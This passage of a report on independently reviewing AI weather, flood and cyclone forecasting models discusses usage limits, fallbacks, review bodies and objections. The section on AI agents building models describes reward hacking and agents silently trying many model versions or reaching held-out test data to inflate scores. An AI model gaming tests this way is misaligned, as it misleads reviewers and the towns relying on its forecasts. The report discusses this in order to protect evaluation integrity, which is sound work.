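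The limit has to be based on rainfall, because the AI's forecast hardly changes once the model becomes unreliable. As rainfall increased from 120% to 140%, the forecast rose by only 60 m³/s, well within the 10% error that the pass mark allows. A forecast of 1,210 m³/s could therefore mean a flood just below the top of the levee or one of 1,500 m³/s. A rule to switch models when the AI forecasts overtopping would never take effect, since the AI's forecast peak stayed below 1,300 m³/s in every scenario.

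The rainfall is a forecast, so the rule should use the whole ensemble. Suppose 44 of 50 members bring 110% of the training maximum and six bring 130%. The average is about 112%, which would leave the AI in use. But in the physics-based model, the river overtops the levee when rainfall exceeds 124%, so the chance of overtopping is 12% (6 of 50) and the town should evacuate. Judging by the scaled storms, none of the AI's 50 predicted peaks would reach the top of the levee. The physics-based model should therefore replace the AI as soon as any member exceeds 120%.

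The physics-based model needs limits too, since models of this kind badly underestimated large floods in central Europe. At 120%, it predicts a peak of 1,250 m³/s, only 50 m³/s below the levee's capacity. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation above about 39 m³/s, the chance of overtopping exceeds the 10% trigger.

### The fallback and the wording

If staff start the fallback only in an emergency, they may find that its licence has expired or its data feed is broken. The town should run the physics-based model with every forecast, confirm that it finishes early enough to leave time for an evacuation, and practise the switch. If the forecast rain hovers around 120%, the source of the warning could change every few hours, so once the town has switched to the physics-based model, it should keep using it until the storm has passed. The town should make the same switch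 when missing data prevent the automatic checks from running. It should also agree beforehand on a simple rule in case the fallback fails too, such as evacuating when an upstream gauge passes a set level.

The wording must make clear whether the danger is low or uncertain. Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing predictions only inside the area of applicability. This works for a map of soils or forests, but residents could take a blank area on a flood map to mean that they are safe. They could also read "low confidence" as a low chance of flooding. A better message for the invented town would be: "Forecast rain is above the AI model's tested limit. The flood office's river model gives a peak of 1,500 m³/s, and the levee overtops at 1,300. Evacuate now." The emergency manager needs the reason for switching models, while residents may need only the last sentence.

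### When to test again

Test results apply to one version of a model with one set of inputs, so the limits should list the changes that suspend them. (Who can approve and lift a suspension is a matter for independent review.)

The bound from 30 clean floods applies only to the model version that was tested. The tester should repeat all the tests on a new version, including the scenarios the old one passed, because retraining can improve one response and damage another. If the developer has added the old test floods to the training data, the tester also needs new ones. Kelp and colleagues argue that data preparation, such as unit conversion and scaling, is part of the model, so changing it also creates a new version.

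A replacement gauge may read slightly higher than the old one, and a new satellite may measure water differently. Upgrading an upstream weather model also changes the inputs, and ECMWF found that better starting data from such an upgrade made AIFS less accurate. The agency should temporarily run the old and new inputs side by side and compare the resulting forecasts. If the old sensor has already failed, the model moves to the supervised range until it passes its tests again.

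The town should define a **near miss** in advance, for example as a flood within the permitted range whose peak differs from the forecast by more than 10%, even if the levee held. If the model fails on the next flood after 30 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 9.5% to about 14%. The cause matters more than the new figure, because a blocked gauge can be repaired, but an error that grows with the rain suggests that the limit is too high. A correct warning can also be a near miss if the rain forecast was too high and the river model too low, so the two errors cancelled.

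A new dam, a raised levee or a burned hillside can make a model wrong even if its software hasn't changed. People may not think to report such changes to the tester, so the limits should also have an expiry date, such as the start of each flood season.

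## Independent review and its power to set limits

Developers who test their own models choose the test events, the comparison and the results to publish, and they usually gain if the model passes. In an independent review, people who neither built the model nor profit from its approval make those choices. The reviewers should also control changes to the model's limits of use. Any forecaster on duty should be able to suspend a model after a suspicious forecast, but only the reviewers should be able to lift the suspension, since the developer has a reason to call the fault minor.

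### What reviewers need to see

Each item the developer hands over makes different checks possible.

| Item | What reviewers can check with it |
|---|---|
| An archive of dated forecasts | Accuracy, false alarms and calibration on past events |
| A frozen model (one fixed version they can run) | Scenarios, changes to single inputs, and events of their own choosing |
| The model's weights and training details | The calculation inside the network |
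| Training dates and a list of training data | Whether the test events were new to the model |
| The code behind the published scores | Errors in the calculation, and weak comparisons |
| A log of every test, including failed ones | Whether the published results are a selection |

Reviewers can do a useful review with only an archive of a model's forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates cyclone forecasts from two Google models using archives that anyone can download. It scores every model over the same box around the storm's observed track, whether or not the tracking software finds a cyclone in the forecast, so failing to produce a storm still counts against a model. But to learn how a forecast would have changed with warmer water or drier air, reviewers must be able to run the model. Kelp and colleagues add that a full physical evaluation needs weights and training details,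 which closed systems do not provide.

Reviewers need to know which dates a model's training data covers, even if they bring their own observations. Aitken and colleagues point out that rain gauges and a reanalysis measure the same weather. If a model was trained on the reanalysis for 2015, its training data already included that year's storms, so gauge readings from 2015 are not an independent test. Testing a global model in a new country does not help, because its training data covered every country.

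The code matters because a performance figure means little unless readers know how it was calculated. In one of Aitken and colleagues' hypothetical cases, group A reports a 5% improvement over the historical average and group B reports 30%. Group A tested its model on new data against a demanding version of the average, while group B tested on its own training data against a poor version. A buyer who sees only the percentages would choose group B's model, even though it is worse.

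### From rerunning the results to a decision

A sensible review starts with cheap checks that could end it early:

1. Agree on the statement of use, the pass marks and the reference data, and record which version is under review.
2. Rerun the developer's main result. If it does not come out the same, stop until the developer explains why.
3. Compare the model with the simplest plausible alternative and with the best free one.
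4. Check the test events against the training dates and the log of tests.
5. Run new tests that the developer has not seen, concentrating on conditions near the edge of the proposed limits.
6. Show the findings to the developer, who may correct factual errors but not the conclusions.
7. Publish the decision, the reasons and the failed tests.

The reviewers can approve the full range of conditions the developer asked for, approve a narrower range, require a second model to be used alongside the first, or refuse approval. Untested conditions stay outside the approved range, because otherwise a developer would gain by withholding results.

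A review can reach a decision that no one has to follow. The four main forms of review differ most in what happens to a model that does badly.

| Form | What the reviewers work from | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Forecasts of past events | Users learn of the weakness and may adjust |
| Reanalysis of a published claim | The original team's data | The claim loses support |
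| Forecasts lodged before the event | Forecasts or code fixed in advance | A low public score |
| Approval with legal force | The model, its code and its developers | Nobody may use the model for the regulated purpose |

### Outside evaluation of Google's cyclone model

In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) opened a public website for its experimental cyclone forecasts and offered an archive of past tracks for outsiders to test. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using the company's model in its official forecasts the same year, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

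A later test by the University at Albany grew out of a graduate class led by atmospheric scientist Brian Tang and appeared in the journal *Geophysical Research Letters*. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), gives the main results. The team examined 385 tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. Google's model forecast both track and intensity better than the US government's hurricane models from one to five days ahead, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. For rapid intensification, when winds strengthen by at least 56 km/h in 24 hours, the model was as reliable as existing tools and raised fewer false alarms.

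The team also found that the model tends to underestimate storms' peak strength, that its accuracy varies between ocean basins, and that its range of probable outcomes is too narrow. The last two faults make the first harder to correct. For example, a fixed increase to every predicted peak may be right for the Atlantic but wrong for the Indian Ocean.

A range that is too narrow can also leave a user who acts on probabilities unprepared for a dangerous storm. Suppose the best estimate of a storm's peak wind is 200 km/h and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 km/h. The chance of winds above 230 km/h is then 16%. If the model's ensemble has a standard deviation of only 18 km/h, it gives a chance of 5%, and a port that secures its cranes only when the chance reaches 10% would leave them unsecured.

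About three of the four years in the Albany sample came before Google's public launch, so for those storms reviewers have to rely on forecasts that nobody outside Google could see at the time. Those forecasts are a fair test only if the model version that made them had not trained on the same storms. Live forecasts support the finding on tracks. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the model had the year's most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, ahead of NHC's own. The finding on peak intensity will take longer to check because there are few very strong storms. The 2025 Atlantic season had only five hurricanes, although three reached Category 5 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

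Journal referees also examined the model, and *Nature* published their reports on the paper that describes it, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet and colleagues, 2026). One referee objected that the first draft claimed forecasts up to 15 days ahead but offered little evidence beyond five. The same referee noticed that the paper scored a storm only when every model had forecast it. Suppose ten storms form and a cautious model forecasts only the four easiest. Scoring all the models on those four would make the cautious one look excellent and hide its six misses. The referee therefore asked for each model's hit rate.

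Another referee doubted whether training the model to score well at each point separately would produce realistic patterns of uncertainty across a whole storm. The referees also asked for a fuller account of the model's limitations. After the revision, one of them ran the demonstration code but noted that the architecture and weights were still missing, though another had found the code sufficient in the first round. Referees decide whether a paper deserves publication, which they can do without running the model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it was releasing the cyclone model as open source, which makes deeper tests possible.

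### A deep network matched by two parameters

Reviewers can sometimes learn a great deal without new events or access to the model. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a deep neural network in *Nature* that predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The network received 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in each small block of ground, and it had six hidden layers of 50 units each. It therefore had

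(12 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13,451

adjustable parameters. The team measured success by the chance that the network would rank a block with an aftershock above one without. The network scored 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard stress calculation.

The following year, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo replied in the same journal. They matched the score with a two-parameter logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. Most of the useful information came from how far a block was from the fault and how much the fault had slipped.

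The network's score was real, but it looked more impressive than it was because DeVries and colleagues had compared the network with a stress calculation that performed poorly, and not with distance. Aftershocks cluster near the fault, so any method that ranks near blocks above distant ones will do well on this measure. The reply removed the reason for preferring the network to the two-parameter model, since anyone can inspect two parameters and see what the model will do for an unusually large earthquake. It gave no reason to think that the network would fail in use.

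Reanalysis takes few resources, but it depends on the original team releasing its data. It also tests only the published claim, and it cannot supply an example of the event a town fears if the data contain none.

### Forecasts lodged before the event

Earthquake scientists had already built a system that prevents hindsight from influencing forecast tests, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began in 2007. Researchers submit their forecasts or code to a testing centre, and developers can't adjust a model after submitting it. The centre runs the code itself and scores the results against an earthquake catalogue named in advance.

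A forecast in this system gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell of a map. One of the scores compares two forecasts, A and B, after N earthquakes have happened:

G = (1/N) Σ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) − (A_total − B_total)/N.

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are A's and B's expected numbers of earthquakes in the cell where earthquake i occurred, and the totals are sums over all cells. If A's numbers are twice B's in the cells where earthquakes occurred and lower elsewhere, so that the totals are equal, G is ln 2, or 0.69, in A's favour. If A's numbers are twice B's in every cell, and B's total is the correct one, N, then G is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, because the second term subtracts 1 for A's excess total.

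The weakness of this method is that it takes a long time. A forerunner of CSEP collected earthquake forecasts for California covering 2006 to 2010, and only 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred in those five years. The most successful forecast was a smoothed map of past earthquakes, including small ones. If a river floods seriously once in 20 years, reviewers could not gather enough evidence from a single site within their careers, so they would have to pool results from many rivers.

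Weather forecasts can be checked much sooner. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026) is a real-time competition in forecasting the weather several weeks ahead, endorsed by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency. Teams submit probabilities for temperature, pressure and rainfall before anyone knows the outcome. The first year is complete, and ECMWF plans to continue the competition as a long-term benchmark. But it tests forecasts of conditions averaged over a week, so a good ranking is little evidence of how well a model would predict the peak of a flood or help warn a town.

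Companies may not want to publish forecasts they sell. Aitken and colleagues suggest leaving them with a trusted third party, or publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. Nobody can read the forecast from the hash, but if the company later changes a single digit in the file, the code no longer matches. A company could still submit ten forecasts and reveal only the best one. The register should therefore accept one forecast per model and date, and count any forecast the company doesn't reveal as a miss.

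### Approval with legal force in Florida

Florida has given reviewers the power to keep a model out of use. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, and in 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to review the models that insurers use to estimate hurricane losses. These models combine a hazard model with an impact model and simulate many thousands of years of storms. An insurer that uses a model to justify its home insurance prices must use one that the commission has accepted.

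A team of specialists in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing visits the developer and examines the code and confidential data. The commission, which can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings, votes on whether the model meets the commission's published standards. A model must meet all of them, so one that simulates storm tracks very well still fails if it treats roofs poorly.

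Some of the standards work like the single-input tests for hazard models. With everything else held constant, the estimated loss must not rise when a building is better constructed or has storm shutters, and it must fall when the policyholder's deductible rises. The reasoning applies to any kind of model, and a machine learning component would have to meet these standards too. That could be difficult to show for an ordinary neural network, because passing the tests on a million houses does not prove that it would pass on the next one. A developer could instead use a network whose design prevents the estimated loss from rising with construction quality. The developer would find it harder to satisfy specialists who ask for the engineering reason behind a damage estimate if the only answer is that the network learned it.

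Under the commission's rules, approval also applies only to a specific version of a model. Any revision that changes an estimated loss in Florida needs a new version number, so a developer cannot improve an accepted model without disclosing the change.

This is the strongest of the four forms, but its scope is narrow. The commission judges models' estimates of long-run average losses and the size of rare losses, which are used to set insurance prices. Its approval doesn't show that a model can forecast the damage from a storm two days offshore. Accepted models can also estimate different losses for the same house, because the standards rule out bad methods without identifying a single correct answer.

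### When AI agents build the model

All these forms of review assume that somebody knows how the developer used the test data. Aitken and colleagues point out that nobody may know this when AI agents design the model. Under some conditions, advanced AI systems score well on a test by unintended means, such as finding the answers, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Scientists normally trust one another to report honestly how they used their data, but a researcher cannot vouch for what an agent did unobserved.

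An agent can spoil a test without reading the answers, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose every version is equally good, and their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the best of ten versions will look about 4.6% better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 9.7% better. A human team might stop at ten, but an agent can try 1,000 without anyone noticing how many it tried.

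Aitken and colleagues want humans to be able to certify that no human or AI misused the test data. They leave open how to do this but mention two possibilities. Developers could restrict agents to small, well-specified tasks and make every research decision themselves, or future agents might include a way to verify what information they used for each decision.

Some developers already keep records that would help an independent reviewer. *Causal-prior-constrained deep learning for rapid-intensification warning of western North Pacific tropical cyclones* (2026) describes a model whose developers compared 22 candidates on data from 2018 and 2019, ranked each by its performance in the worse of the two years, and combined five of them. They then evaluated the combined model once on the test data and logged that use in a file they call a receipt. They also stored hashes that identify the data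 rows, so a later reader can check that nobody swapped the data.

A receipt proves that the logged test took place, but it cannot rule out an earlier, unlogged one, especially if an agent had access to the files. It would be safer for reviewers to keep the test data on their own computers, accept one submission and return a single score. Even this is imperfect for weather, because an agent with internet access can download public records of past storms. The best protection against this kind of misuse is to require forecasts before the events happen, since only future data is certain to be unavailable to the agent.

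### What official bodies require now

WMO's rules cover forecasting centres more than individual models. Its manual for the global forecasting system requires the centres it designates for global forecasts to calculate a standard set of accuracy scores and share them through a lead centre. These scores make it possible to compare centres, but the requirement sets no minimum score that a model must reach before a country can use it for warnings.

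National services mostly review their own models. They run a new model alongside the old one, score both and let forecasters decide how much weight to give the new one. Some have used outside reviewers. In the early 2010s, a US programme to improve hurricane forecasts asked a team at the National Center for Atmospheric Research to score experimental models on several past seasons. The team was separate from the people who built the models, and National Hurricane Center forecasters received only the models that improved on the best existing guidance.

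NHC is less clearly independent of Google, whose model it uses. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency that NHC belongs to, describes NHC and Google as partners in developing AI forecasts, and NHC also publishes the annual check of hurricane forecasts. Its forecasters have good reason to want an accurate tool, and they compare the model with others before issuing a forecast. But an evaluation by a partner does not replace an independent one like Albany's.

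The largest gap is in private services built on public forecasts, such as flood-risk ratings for banks or advice for farmers. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 371 climate service providers in the European Union. Public institutions supply most of the basic data and control their own computers and quality checks. Private firms supply most of the tailored products, often using AI models and cloud computing rented from a few large companies. Larosa and colleagues argue that no public authority audits that infrastructure or can guarantee that it will remain available. They also find it unclear how the EU's AI Act classifies climate services, so providers can't be sure which of the Act's duties apply to them.

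### Proposals for a standing reviewer

Ullrich and colleagues propose a permanent, trusted organisation to compare AI models with physics-based ones at regular intervals. They write about models of the whole climate system, whose developers have long compared their models with one another. These comparisons began in the early 1980s, when the climate scientist Robert Cess organised tests of how different models responded to the same sea temperatures, and grew into the projects that now compare climate models worldwide. Ullrich and colleagues credit the comparisons with much of the improvement in the models.

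The plan has five parts. The community would reuse existing code, data and scores; assemble simple tests with known answers; compare AI models with every other kind of model; agree on a framework that can be extended; and appoint the independent party to run it. Developers would commit to open code, trained models and data in a common format. The independent party would validate and collate the results, which would stop developers from publishing only their most favorable scores.

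Tests designed for physics-based models may need some changes before they suit AI models. Ullrich and colleagues started SFNO, the AI weather model later used in the Oroville and Xynthia experiments, from an artificial atmosphere that did not vary with longitude. A realistic wave developed, but the outlines of continents and mountains soon appeared in the forecast. SFNO had learned the Earth's geography, and the researchers had no way to turn off its influence. A reviewer who expected the textbook answer would have to decide whether this was a failure.

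Kelp and colleagues address NASA, in a paper for the National Academies' ten-year plan for Earth science from space, covering 2028 to 2037. They recommend three activities:

- **Open datasets for physical tests.** NASA would pair observations with the quantities that explain them, such as emissions and reaction rates, and would include record-breaking events. Where the full data are too large to store, it could offer packaged models that recreate them on demand.
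- **A shared reporting standard.** Each model release would state, for example, how closely the model conserves mass, whether a set change in emissions produces the expected change in pollution, and how accurate the model is under extreme conditions. It would also document how the developers prepared the data.
- **A research programme on the safety of these models.** This would study how training shapes a model's physical behaviour and try to predict failures before the model is in use.

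NASA already sets quality standards for its satellite products, so the second activity would extend a familiar practice. But neither proposal gives its reviewer Florida's power to refuse a model. A reporting standard that no one enforces has the same weakness as WMO's scores. A developer could report honestly that a model fails to conserve mass, and an agency could still buy it.

Aitken and colleagues' proposal comes closer to certification. Researchers, companies, non-profits and weather agencies would agree on a checklist for farm forecasts, train newcomers to use it and certify those who follow it. WMO or regional bodies could later take over the scheme. Buyers could then require the certificate, so developers who wanted their business would have to follow the checklist even without a new law. The economic argument is that buyers who can't tell good forecasts from bad ones will choose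 the cheap ones, so careful developers will lose business to careless ones.

### Objections to independent review

Companies may refuse to hand over a model that cost them millions to develop. This need not prevent a review, because specialists can examine secrets on the developer's premises without publishing them, as they do in Florida. Where a developer still refuses, Aitken and colleagues would require the company to prove that its model beats the best open ones at the particular task. The open models should first receive the same local corrections, or the company would win merely by having tuned its own. This rule works for accuracy, but reviewers can't infer from a list of scores how a model behaves physically in conditions that have never occurred, so a closed model should have narrower limits.

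Some independent reviews cost little. The Albany evaluation started in a classroom, and Mignan and Broccardo needed little more than the published data. Retraining a large network without its strongest storms is far more expensive, and a town cannot pay for it. But many towns use the same few models, so a national service or a group of insurers could pay for one thorough review of each model. Each town would then need to test only local details, such as the river, the levee and the trigger for evacuation. Aitken and colleagues designed their checklist so that a small team could complete it.

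Reviewers can be financially independent and still repeat the builders' mistakes if they share the same data and assumptions. One of *Nature*'s referees pointed out that Alet and colleagues relied on US estimates of cyclone intensity, and asked them to discuss the implications for data quality in other parts of the world. Their model was trained and tested on storms from the same international archive, so a bias in that archive would affect both training and testing. Florida has a similar problem because its standards direct all developers to the same official record of past hurricanes. Public benchmarks such as *TCBench* (2026), which covers cyclone track and intensity, make models easier to compare but can spread one dataset's errors to every comparison. A review team should therefore include at least one person who works with different measurements, such as a local hydrologist with gauge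 records, and who has the authority to choose the reference data for one of the tests.

Once developers know the tests, they can train their models to pass them, which Ullrich and colleagues call metric hacking. They argue that developers who must publish every score will find it almost impossible to optimise all of them at once, and that if the scores reflect real physics, a model that satisfies them all will be a better model. The first argument is persuasive for well-observed weather but less so for rare hazards, where a long list of scores can miss the one failure that matters, as happened when FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones. Reviewers should keep some tests unpublished and replace a test after using it in a decision, because developers can learn from the result what to fix.

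Kelp and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help probe other models, which would make it easier to keep inventing new tests. Reviewers would then face the same difficulty as the builders, because they would have to confirm that their own agents had run the tests properly.

**Reviews can arrive too late.** If a review takes nine months and the developer replaces the model every year, the review will describe the version in service for only three months out of twelve, even if it starts on the day of release. This happened with Google's cyclone model: news of the Albany results came in November 2026, but Google had already described a successor in September. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports slightly smaller errors in track and intensity than the previous version, which was nearly identical to the cyclone model. It also reports that the new ensemble's spread is generally even narrower relative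 to its errors, for both the intensity and the extent of storms, perhaps because the larger network overfitted the cyclone data. The fault that Albany found in the old model may therefore be worse in the new one, although a user who knew only about the smaller errors would have expected it to improve.

Google's developers disclosed the fault themselves, which helped users more than waiting for an outside study would have. But disclosure by developers can't be the only safeguard, because it depends on their looking for the fault and choosing to publish it. A service can protect itself by keeping the approved version in use until the new one has passed review. If the new version is better, people receive worse warnings during the delay. To shorten it, the developer can run both versions side by side from the first day and submit the new one's forecasts to the reviewers. The reviewers can then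 repeat the automatic tests at once and spend their time on the responses that have changed.
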